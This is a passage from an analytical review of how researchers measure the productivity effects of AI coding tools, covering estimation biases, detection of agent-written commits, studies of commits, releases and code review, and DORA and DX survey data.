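Demirer and colleagues take each match's record from one year earlier, so a developer who took up an agent in 2025 is compared with someone working in 2024. This rules out hidden use of the newest tools among the matches, though not use of chatbots or autocomplete. It also avoids comparing adopters with people who still had no agent late in 2025, who may be less active in general. But the two groups are observed a year apart. If a tax cut raised everyone's output in 2025, an ordinary difference-in-differences would remove that increase, while this comparison would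 count it as an effect of AI.

### When the unit of work changes

Counts of commits and pull requests can also change because their size changed. When an agent writes the description and opens the pull request, each one takes less work, so a developer may split the same change into more of them, and the count overstates the gain. If an agent returns a whole feature in one commit, the count understates it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sampled 41 commits by the OpenHands agent and 58 by people in the same projects. The agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for the human ones.

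Project settings also affect commit counts. Many teams *squash* a pull request when they merge it, which combines all its commits into one. A team that moves from direct commits to squashed pull requests would show fewer commits for the same work.

To see whether developers are splitting work into smaller commits, researchers usually compare the average commit size before and after adoption. Demirer and colleagues found no fall in lines per commit. This is somewhat reassuring, but AI tools tend to write longer code, so each commit could contain less work without having fewer lines. Releases are a safer measure because producing one takes more than a quick description, although teams can split those too. Defining each task in advance, as METR did, also helps.

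### When staff aim at the number

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amazon was an example in 2026. The company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and an internal leaderboard called Kirorank ranked employees by their use of its Kiro coding platform. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that some employees ran the company's AI on trivial tasks to raise their count of *tokens*, the small chunks of text that models process. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several said they feared managers were watching anyway.

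Amazon withdrew the leaderboard that month. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell asked employees to stop using AI when they had no real need for it, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. A spokesperson quoted by the Miami Herald said a group of employees had created the leaderboard as an informal tracker. Meta had a similar leaderboard, and The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their token totals.

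In an October memo, Amazon vice president Terk Terkowitz called token and line counts "deeply flawed" ways to judge productivity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Terkowitz also wrote that AI-use figures correlate well with the results that matter, and encouraged managers to compare their heaviest and lightest users. Jellyfish makes the same comparison on a larger scale, and both have the same weakness.

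When staff pad their numbers to meet a target, estimates of AI's effect can be too low or too high, depending on what the target measures. If the target is token use, padding puts people who produced nothing extra in the "heavy user" group, which makes AI look less effective. If the target is lines of code or pull requests, padding raises measured output, and this will look like a gain from AI if the target was introduced along with the tool. Researchers can look for a jump on the date a target began, and prefer outcomes that staff can't easily inflate, such as use by customers.

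### What else changed after 2022

Many other things that affect software work changed in the same years. An ordinary difference-in-differences removes whatever affects both groups equally, so the other changes are most troublesome for simple trends, site-wide totals and comparisons with an earlier year.

**Hiring cuts and layoffs.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began large layoffs in late 2022. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* describes teams of a dozen that were cut in half but still expected to produce the same amount of code. If such a team meets its target, output per developer doubles, but that figure can't separate the effect of AI from that of longer hours or neglected maintenance. Layoffs also lower a company's total commits and releases, and can increase incidents if the people who knew a system have left.

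**Interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, and began cutting it in September 2024. Higher rates give investors less reason to fund young companies that are losing money, which would reduce hiring, new products and new applications. The cuts would increase them again, just as coding agents arrived. The effect on output per developer is unclear, because firms that hire less may also drop their least productive projects.

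**US tax rules.** Before 2022, American companies could deduct the cost of developing software in the year they paid it. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work abroad. A company with $1 million in sales that spent all of it on US developers previously had no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the five-year period began at mid-year, so it owed 21% tax on the remaining $900,000, or $189,000. A law of July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for domestic work from the 2025 tax year. The first change would have reduced developer jobs and total code, and the second would have raised them while agents were spreading. Neither should much affect how long a single task takes.

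**Newcomers.** AI tools also brought in people who had never programmed or had stopped long ago. Amazon's head of human resources, a former developer, wrote 100,000 lines of code with AI after a 25-year gap, according to PPC Land's *Amazon HR chief wrote 100,000 lines of code after cutting 30,000 jobs*. Newcomers raise total lines, new projects and new applications, and probably lower average downloads and commits per person. Their software is an effect of AI, but it doesn't show that existing developers became faster. Demirer and colleagues count only people who were already committing code at least eleven weeks before they adopted a tool.

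Event studies also leave out projects that adopt AI soon after starting, because these have no usable "before" period. Khosravani and Mockus checked the age of 28 projects that used OpenHands and found that 19 had adopted it within 30 days of starting. AI may help most with this kind of work.

Precise timing can separate the effect of AI from some of these other causes. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among the earliest adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Tax rules and interest rates can't easily explain a jump at that time.

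### Finding AI-written code

All these comparisons depend on knowing who used AI, which researchers usually infer from traces. Until recently, they relied on developers choosing to label their AI-written code. Agents now leave marks themselves, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes these marks as a reliable way to detect such code at scale. Khosravani and Mockus tested how much the marks reveal by searching more than 180 million code repositories, in snapshots taken between December 2024 and April 2026.

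Some agents commit under their own *bot account*. Searching for these accounts is easy and almost never misidentifies a commit, but it misses most of Claude Code's work, which appears under the developer's name with a *co-author line* or similar note in the commit message. In the October 2025 snapshot, the account search found 28,154 commits by Claude Code, only 3.3% of the 850,157 found when those notes were also counted. Even the larger figure is a minimum, since developers can remove the notes.

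Searches for such notes are also error-prone. Khosravani and Mockus's first search pattern for the Replit agent matched four commits, and the corrected one matched 312,705. In a hand check, 75% of the message matches in the October 2025 snapshot were genuine, as were about 90% of those in April 2026.

*Configuration files*, which give an agent standing instructions for a project, reveal tools that leave no mark on commits. GitHub Copilot's file appeared in 92,276 projects, although fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of Copilot. A file shows that someone set up the tool, but the team may not have kept using it. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude file, 64% also had a commit with Claude's signature. When He and colleagues kept only projects where the people who edited the Cursor files wrote at least 80% of the commits, the increase in warnings and complexity was larger, probably because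 counting occasional users as adopters had diluted it.

Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, because squashing commits removes the agent's signature, but a separate dataset lists 814,522 Codex pull requests. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with few pull requests (5,137) relative to its commits. A researcher who counts only commits or only pull requests will reach the wrong conclusion about which tool people use.

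*Classifiers* are programs trained to recognise AI-written code from the code itself, so they can detect it even when nobody has labelled it. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues applied one to more than 30 million commits and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that commits signed by Claude Code, one of many tools, passed 5% of all public commits in early 2026. The two figures use different units and populations, but much of the gap probably comes from unlabelled AI code. Classifiers mistake some human code for AI code and some AI code for human code, and they can become less accurate as models change their style.

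Private projects are the largest gap in public data on AI use. Demirer and colleagues checked their public traces of autonomous agents against GitHub's internal data on actual use for November 2025. The traces identified 24% of the users, although those users did 73% of their agent activity in public. An undercount this large makes AI's share of all code look too small and leaves unidentified AI users in the comparison group. Part of any rise in the count may also come from tools that have started labeling their output.

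The table gives the usual direction of each bias, which can differ in a particular study.

| Threat | Likely bias in the estimated effect of AI | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Output was rising or falling anyway | Same direction as the trend | Difference-in-differences with a pre-trend test |
| Adopters differ from non-adopters | Usually upward; downward if weaker teams adopt first | Match on past activity; compare with later adopters |
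| Adoption during a busy spell | Upward, most of all in the first weeks | Match on activity at adoption; rely on later weeks; test non-AI tools |
| Early adopters serve as a baseline for later ones | Downward if gains are still growing | Use only months without the tool as the baseline |
| Comparison group uses AI unseen | Downward | Take the comparison from an earlier year; drop projects with traces of AI |
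| Commits or pull requests change size | Upward if smaller, downward if larger | Check size; define tasks in advance; count releases |
| AI writes longer code | Upward for lines and files | Use commits, pull requests or releases |
| Staff aim at lines or pull requests | Upward | Look for jumps when a target starts; use customer outcomes |
| Staff pad their AI use | Downward when comparing heavy and light users | Measure completed work, not tokens |
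| Layoffs | Upward for output per developer, downward for totals | Compare teams with similar cuts; track hours |
| Interest rates | Downward for new products as rates rose, upward as they fell | Compare firms with similar funding over the same months |
| US tax changes | Downward for jobs and total code from 2022, upward from 2025 | Compare with developers outside the US |
| Newcomers | Upward for totals, downward for averages per person | Follow people who were active before adopting |
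| AI code goes undetected | Downward for AI's share; downward for its effect if hidden users are in the comparison group | Combine several traces; check samples by hand; use firms' internal data |

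## From more code to more releases

Demirer and colleagues used their comparison of GitHub developers with similar people from a year earlier to measure the gains from AI tools at successive stages of production, from lines of code to published releases. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed.

### Commits across three generations of tools

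Autocomplete raised weekly commits by 36%. Interactive agents raised the commits that people made themselves by 109%. Autonomous agents added commits of their own, equal to 34% of their users' previous rate. The paper's headline figures are rounded running totals of these estimates, at 40% for autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added as well. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025. The 180% therefore combines estimates from different groups, and no single group showed a rise that large.

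In Microsoft's internal data, people who start using an autonomous agent also use interactive agents about five times as much as before. To separate the two effects, Demirer and colleagues counted every commit in an agent's pull request as the autonomous agent's output and attributed the rest of the rise to interactive agents. If an autonomous agent takes over routine work and its user writes other code in the time saved, that code counts towards interactive agents. The 109% estimate for interactive agents may therefore be too high, and the 34% estimate for autonomous agents too low.

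The gain also varied by tool. Commits rose by 199% among Claude Code users, 94% among Codex users and 43% among users of Copilot's interactive agent. Claude Code runs mainly from a command line, which may attract more skilled programmers, so some of the spread may reflect differences between users rather than tools. The data can't separate the two explanations.

Less active developers had much larger percentage gains. The last column of this table multiplies the first two, so its figures are approximate.

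| Activity before adopting an interactive agent | Commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The headline figures average each developer's percentage gain, which gives the least active people a lot of weight. The plain average of the four gains in the table is 118%, but the four groups' combined commits rise from 26.8 a week to about 45.5, or 70%.

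Even 70% probably overstates the rise in total commits, because the 62% for the most active quarter is an average of individual developers' percentage gains. Demirer and colleagues also measured the gain in commits for each tenth of developers and only then converted it to a percentage. By that method, interactive agents raised commits by 12% for the most active tenth and 25% for the next tenth. The most active quarter makes about three-quarters of all the commits in the table, so the effect on total output depends mostly on them. The 109% is a reasonable estimate of how much a typical adopter's commits rise, but a poor guide to how much more code a group of adopters produces.

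### From lines to releases

The gains shrink at almost every step towards a finished product. The table gives percentage changes for each generation of tools. The last two rows are for tools without AI, which Demirer and colleagues used to test their method.

| Tool | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
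| Interactive agents | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Autonomous agents (their own output) | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | – |
| GitHub Pro (no AI) | 179 | 26 | 14 | −23 | 4 | 8 |
| Docker (no AI) | 183 | 68 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 12 |

Users of interactive agents changed more than eight times as many lines as before, but opened only 65% more pull requests and had 20% more releases. With autonomous agents, however, pull requests rose by more than commits, probably because these agents open pull requests themselves. They can't publish releases, and Demirer and colleagues couldn't separate a person's contribution to a release from an agent's, so the 20% already includes any help that autonomous agents gave with releases.

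Averaging developers' individual percentage changes inflates the figures for lines even more than those for commits. In the version that divides developers into tenths, the tenth who had changed the fewest lines increased their output by about 13,000%, while output fell 3% for the tenth who had changed the most. AI tools also write longer code, so the steep drop from the figures for lines to those for commits is partly a result of measuring output in lines.

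For each developer, Demirer and colleagues counted how many of the projects the developer had committed to in the past twelve weeks published at least one release in a given week. A developer gets credit even if a colleague published the release, and two releases from one project in the same week count once. Someone who starts contributing to more projects will therefore collect more releases, even if none of the projects publishes more often. Users of interactive agents contributed to 26% more projects, which may explain some of the 20% increase in releases.

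A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the release estimate leaves out anyone who had no releases in the eleven weeks before adoption. The release analysis covers about 14,000 agent adoptions, or 12% of the roughly 121,000 in the commit analysis. The 20% estimate describes people who were already releasing software. Including people who published their first release with an agent's help could make the effect larger. But the tenth of developers with the most releases beforehand had no detectable gain (−0.7%, standard error 2.1 points).

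The estimate applies mainly to open-source work, because the public data leave out most agent users and much company software never has a numbered release.

Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and by about 38% among people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent. They rose by 1% among users of Copilot's interactive agent and by 0.2% among Codex users, although Codex users opened 62% more pull requests. The 20% average therefore combines clear gains in two groups with almost no change in the other two. It depends heavily on the adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, who make up about half of the release sample.

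### What the placebo tools show

The two tools without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker, show how much of the measured gain could come from developers adopting a tool just as a busy spell begins. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any machine. The researchers dated Docker adoption from a developer's first commit of a Docker file, much as they did for Claude Code.

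Commits rose by 137% in the first week for GitHub Pro and by 413% for Docker, but most of that increase faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, the gain was 14% for GitHub Pro, which could be due to chance, and 23% for Docker. Docker may help people work faster, so Demirer and colleagues treat its 23% as the most that busy spells could add to their estimates. Subtracting all 23 points from the 109% gain for interactive agents still leaves 86%, which is strong evidence that agents increased commits.

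The test gives much weaker evidence that AI increased releases than that it increased commits. The estimated gain in releases is 20% for interactive agents, 10% for autocomplete and 12% for Docker. The 8-percentage-point difference between interactive agents and Docker has a 95% interval of about −3 to +18 if we treat the two estimates as independent, so chance could explain it. The GitHub Pro estimate for releases comes from only 273 developers and is too imprecise to help. Docker may really increase releases, since it is a tool for packaging software, and subtracting its gain would then understate AI's effect.

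### A model of bottlenecks

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage below with effort at the current stage. Two numbers determine how much a stage gains from extra output below it.

The *output elasticity* is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the output from the stage below rises by 1%. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other. An elasticity of substitution of zero means that the inputs go together in fixed proportions. For example, a factory with 100 caps can't sell more than 100 capped bottles, however many bottles it makes. At high values, one input can largely replace the other.

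If the output of the stage below grows by a factor *A*, and effort at the current stage doesn't change, then output at the current stage grows by a factor of

(*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*,

where *θ* is the output elasticity and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, which were *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25. That makes *ρ* equal to −3, and the formula becomes (0.75 × *A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

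Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *A* is 3.28. Then *A*^−3 is 0.028, the sum in brackets is 0.271, and the result is 1.54, a 54% gain in files. Using 1.54 as the new *A* gives 1.30, a 30% gain in commits, and so on up to releases. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with an unlimited supply of code.

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Model, with 228% more lines | Model, with unlimited lines |
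|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9.1% | 9.4% |

In the model, a tool that produced unlimited code for free would raise releases by only 9.4%, barely more than autocomplete does. Writing code would no longer limit output, which would depend entirely on the effort people put into the later stages.

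This ceiling depends on the assumption that human effort at every later stage stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues call that assumption a significant simplification, because developers who save time writing code can spend it on reviewing and releasing. If they put 20% more effort into each later stage, the ceiling would rise from 9.4% to 31%. The 9.4% is therefore better read as the most a team could gain without putting more effort into the later stages.

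A tool's effect on releases also depends on which stage of development it helps with. A tool that only raised pull requests by 50% would raise releases by 18%, about twice as much as unlimited code would. This could explain why agents increase releases more than autocomplete does. If interactive agents only wrote more lines, the model would predict 9.4% more releases, but the measured gain was 20%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a pull request.

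The good fit is weaker evidence for bottlenecks than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match five numbers. The Docker results also follow a similar pattern. For Docker's 183% rise in lines of code, the same formula predicts gains of 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later stages, and the measured gains were 68%, 23%, 22%, 4% and 12%. Docker doesn't write code, but a busy period might produce the same pattern, because lines of code vary much more from month to month than releases do. Demirer and colleagues describe the calibration as only suggestive. They had no data on how long reviews took, so they inferred the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains.

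### Completed work inside 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied the same question inside companies, where they could also see what happened during review. Their data, from the engineering analytics company Jellyfish, covered about 300 million work events from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records combine code from sites such as GitHub with the firms' task trackers, calendars, staff lists and AI use. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

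Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that the timing was close to accidental, because the security checks, legal approval and pilots required before buying a tool take much longer at some firms than at others. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) similarly compares firms whose Copilot contracts went through review earlier with firms whose reviews came later. The argument fails if firms that approve software quickly are also growing faster or better run.

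In earlier work on the same platform, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from when it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Engineers may have started sooner on personal accounts, which would make the measured effect smaller.

The study found 12% more lines of code, 9% more commits and 5% more pull requests with AI assistants, meaning tools that suggest code in the editor or in a chat window, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three results were significant. These figures cover everyone at an adopting firm, including engineers who rarely opened the tool, so they resemble the effect of offering a tool in a randomized trial, which is also diluted by people who barely use it.

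Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which teams close once the code is live, and completed epics, which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted assistants or agents, but neither rise was statistically significant. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, well below the 30% rise in lines of code.

A count of completed issues would miss a shift to bigger issues. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average after adoption. This makes such a shift less likely, though the check depends on how well the model can judge difficulty.

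The firms may also have used the time in ways that issues and epics don't capture. An earlier version of the study, covering 500 companies, likewise found no significant rise in features shipped and no shift towards higher-value work. In a post about it, Jellyfish suggested that some teams had spent the saved time on testing or cleaning up old code, that others had used AI only for low-risk work such as bug backlogs, and that it was too early to see results. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it has an interest in telling customers to look harder for the gains, but these explanations are plausible.

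### Employment

A firm can use a faster tool to produce more or to employ fewer people. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* describes how a firm needs fewer engineers for the same output when each task takes less time, but needs more of them if cheaper software leads it to build more. Agents can also change which tasks go to junior and senior staff, so who gets hired may change even if the total number of engineers doesn't.

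Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They measured total staff from LinkedIn profiles, and for agents they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. But engineers are a small part of the staff at many firms, so a large cut to engineering could barely show in the total. Their count of engineers active on Jellyfish is more relevant to software work, but there they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a substantial fall is still possible.

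Output per engineer is therefore uncertain too. If completed issues had risen by the full 12% and the number of engineers had fallen by the full 13.8%, output per engineer would be up 30%. Both extremes together are unlikely, and the best estimates show little change in issues or engineers, but the study doesn't rule out a moderate gain in output per engineer.

### Code review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. These are signs that reviewers had more work to do on each change, as well as more changes to review.

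In their model, AI can affect the quality of the code that reaches reviewers as well as how fast it is written. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and spends 30 minutes on each pull request, enough for 20 a week. If colleagues start using agents and send 23% more pull requests, reviewing them all takes 12.3 hours. If each one also takes 10% longer because the code needs more correction, the total rises to 13.5 hours. In ten hours, the reviewer gets through 18 pull requests, down from 20. A tool that speeds up coding can therefore reduce the amount of work that gets finished if it lowers code quality. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, extra code can be wasted but never lowers output.

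Reviewers who fall behind can also look less closely, which seems to have happened at a company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The company sells customer-support software and gives its engineers AI tools without spending limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 46% rise to AI use and the rest of the doubling to company-wide changes that they could not separate from AI.

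The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. During the study, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

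He and colleagues found little change in how many pull requests the company merged or later reversed. They point out that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality when review has become more lenient, since more code can pass without being any better if fewer people check it. Their company also had unusually good conditions for AI, so the results show what a firm keen on the technology can do and probably don't apply to an average firm.

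The two studies suggest that firms can respond differently to the same shortage of reviewers. A firm that keeps its review standards will have longer waits and less extra output, as Chen and Stratton found on average. A firm that relaxes them will merge more code, and any harm will appear later as bugs or as code that nobody on the team understands well. A count of merged pull requests will make the second firm look more productive even if it isn't.

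AI review tools are the obvious remedy. Some researchers and companies want agents to replace human reviewers altogether, while others believe that a person must remain accountable at each step. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. Perhaps the teams with the worst backlogs were the first to adopt it, which would hide a benefit. The developers found AI review more useful when their organisation improved the conditions for review, for example by writing down unwritten rules so that AI tools could apply them, and when authors checked their own code before passing it on.

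### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that coding gains shrink before reaching finished software, but they differ on how large the gains are and where they disappear.

| | Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents | Chen and Stratton, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Individual developers with public projects | Whole firms |
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +109% | +20% |
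| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Finished work | Releases +20% | Issues and epics: no significant rise; more than 12% ruled out |

Much of the gap in lines and commits comes from who the studies measured and how they averaged. Most open-source contributors make only a few commits a week, and averaging individual percentages gives them a lot of weight. Engineers at companies are probably more like the active developers in the GitHub data. There, the most active tenth had 12% more commits and the next tenth had 25% more, close to the 20% Chen and Stratton found. Old company code may also benefit less than new projects. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

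The disagreement about where the gains disappear is harder to explain. In the GitHub data, most of the loss comes early, between lines of code and pull requests. In the firms, lines rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so most of the gain lasted until code review and was lost after that. Chen and Stratton have the better evidence because they directly observed longer reviews and more revisions. The early losses in the GitHub data may have more to do with verbose code and the averaging method than with people slowing the work. A manager who accepts the firm data would add reviewers or improve review tools before buying a faster coding agent.

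The results for finished work may not conflict. In the GitHub data, releases rose by about a third as much as pull requests did. If the same proportion held in the firms, a 23% rise in pull requests would mean about 7% more finished work. That is well within the range Chen and Stratton can't rule out, and it might not be distinguishable from zero in their data. The 20% rise in releases on GitHub also should not be applied to companies, because their coding output rose much less.

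## Delivery speed and release cadence inside organisations

A firm can get each piece of work to its users sooner without finishing more work, or finish more work without changing its release schedule. Neither the count of public releases on GitHub nor Chen and Stratton's count of completed issues would distinguish these cases, so researchers also look at how teams deliver their code.

### Two ways to ship

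DORA's measures of deployment frequency and change lead time can vary independently. Suppose a web shop deploys five times a week, and a typical change takes two days to go from commit to live system. If the shop starts deploying ten times a week but each change still waits two days for a reviewer, frequency doubles and lead time stays at two days. Lead time also excludes work done before the commit. If an agent cuts coding time from three days to one, customers get the change two days earlier, but lead time doesn't change.

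Deployment frequency also depends on how a firm divides its software. A firm that splits one program into ten services and deploys each weekly goes from one deployment a week to ten without shipping anything extra. KubeFM's *Why Better Metrics Do Not Guarantee Better Delivery* (2026), an interview with Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, covers this kind of misreading and how to measure each application or service separately instead of a whole organisation.

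Some teams practise *continuous deployment*, in which every change that passes the automatic checks goes live without anyone picking a release date, and others come close. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) counts 267 changes shipped to DORA's own website that year, more than one per working day. For a team like this, extra output should raise the number of deployments within days.

Other teams release on a fixed calendar. Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, has normally come out every April and October since 2004, and the programming language Python gets a new version each October. Users plan their upgrades around those dates, and a feature that misses one waits for the next. The dates are a policy, so they needn't change when developers write code faster. They can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as when Python's developers cut the gap between versions from about 18 months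 to 12 in 2019, three years before Copilot's general release.

When releases follow a fixed schedule, most of a gain in coding speed doesn't show up in delivery speed. Suppose a team releases every four weeks and a feature takes four days to write. The finished feature waits two weeks on average, so users get it 18 days after work began. If AI halves the writing time, they get it after 16 days, which is 11% sooner, and the team still makes 13 releases a year. For a team that deploys continuously after one day of checks, the same change would cut delivery time from five days to three, which is 40% sooner.

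When releases follow a fixed schedule, extra output can only make each release bigger, and a bigger release is more likely to fail. Suppose one change in 100 causes a failure. A release of 50 changes then has a 39% chance of containing at least one bad change, and a release of 100 has a 63% chance. The change failure rate, which is the share of deployments that cause a failure, rises by more than half even though the individual changes are no worse.

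### DORA's surveys

DORA surveyed software professionals every year from 2014 to 2025. In the 2024 survey, according to *AI Impact Brief*, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in throughput and 7.2% drop in stability, but also with 7.5% better documentation and 3.4% higher perceived code quality. Laura Tacho, an engineering metrics specialist quoted in the brief, attributed the loss of stability to larger changes rather than bad code.

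For the next survey, reported in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), DORA collected answers from nearly 5,000 people between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Higher AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) suggest that people and teams had been learning where the tools help. They attribute the instability to weak testing and slow feedback, which a larger volume of changes exposes.

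The sizes of the two years' effects aren't comparable because DORA reported percentages in 2024 and standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread, in 2025. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) plots the 2025 effects on a scale that ends at 0.2, so even the largest are small. An effect of 0.2 would move a team from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. AI adoption was linked most strongly with how effective individuals felt, second most strongly with instability, and less strongly with throughput.

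A regression on a survey like this compares respondents who report more AI use with those who report less, holding some of their other answers constant. The 1.5% slowdown is a predicted difference between people who each answered once, not a measured change in teams that adopted AI. If faster teams were quicker to adopt AI in 2025, the regression would show the same positive link with throughput as it would if AI had made them faster.

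The respondents also rated their own delivery. People who are cheerful about their work may rate both their AI tools and their team's speed highly, which alone would create a positive link. Cheerfulness would lead people to report less instability, so it can't explain the link between AI and higher instability. That makes the instability finding somewhat more reliable than the one on throughput, though it could still have another cause, such as young companies in a hurry that adopt AI early and also break things often.

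The reversal on throughput between 2024 and 2025 could be due to better tools or to a change in who answered the survey. Nine in ten respondents were using AI at work by 2025, so the comparison had become one between heavier and lighter users. It is also weak evidence about agents, because 61% of developers in that survey had never used one, as the journalist Jennifer Riggins points out in Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*.

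DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run a 2026 survey or publish an annual report, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). It wants to do more observational research and publish more than once a year. Circei regrets the loss of a benchmark from a party with nothing to sell, but Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools. DORA's finding that AI is associated with instability does little to help Google sell them, however. Circei's own company, Waydev, sells engineering measurement and stands to gain if firms look elsewhere for a benchmark.

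### Where DORA's numbers go wrong

DORA's 2026 publication on the return on investment in AI is a guide to a calculator and contains no new survey. The numbers in its worked examples are assumptions for readers to replace. In one example, a firm makes 50 deployments a year, 5% of which fail. Each failure takes four hours to recover from, and downtime costs $100,000 an hour. After adopting AI, the firm makes 56 deployments a year, 6% of which fail, so its yearly downtime cost would rise from $1 million to about $1.34 million.

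The guide's benefits come from two other examples. Six additional features a year bring in almost $1 million, assuming that a third of features succeed and that each success adds 0.5% to revenue of $100 million. The time developers save is worth $11 million, or about 62 salaries at the assumed $176,000, because the firm can avoid hiring. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much time a firm believes AI saves. DORA calls the whole exercise a high-uncertainty estimate.

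It also argues that developers must gain more time than they lose to instability, because the survey effect was larger on individual effectiveness than on instability. That doesn't follow, since the effects are in standard deviations of two different survey scales, neither of which is in hours.

Other writers have since reported the assumptions as results. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) lists the rise from 5% to 6% among the report's findings, along with incident figures that come from the vendor Faros AI. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* credits DORA's 2025 survey with 21% more tasks completed and 98% more pull requests merged, and puts its sample at more than 39,000 respondents. Both percentages also come from Faros, which presents them as its own in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Misattributing these figures presents one vendor's measurements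 of its customers as the result of a public survey, and makes it look as though two sources agree.

### Pull requests at DX's customers

DX, which sells measurements of engineering work, counted its customers' pull requests from November 2024 to February 2026. The first version of the study covered 40 companies and put the rise at about 10%. DX later replaced that figure with results from more than 400 companies, which Noda reports in *AI and engineering velocity*. These companies increased their use of AI tools by 65% on average, and the median company's pull requests rose by 7.76%. The mean rise was about 11%, because a few companies gained much more than the rest.

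In an interview for DX's *AI productivity gains*, founder Abi Noda says DX compared each company with its own past. DX chose companies with more than 100 engineers, of whom over 75% used AI tools each month, and excluded any that had gone through a merger, a stock-market listing or a regulatory upheaval.

DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* covers more than 51,000 developers. Those who used AI daily merged 2.3 pull requests a week, compared with 1.5 for those who used it monthly, and 60% more than those who didn't use it at all. Noda says that the developers using AI were often already the ones who coded most. Treating the 60% difference as the effect of AI would imply a gain several times larger than companies saw over 16 months.

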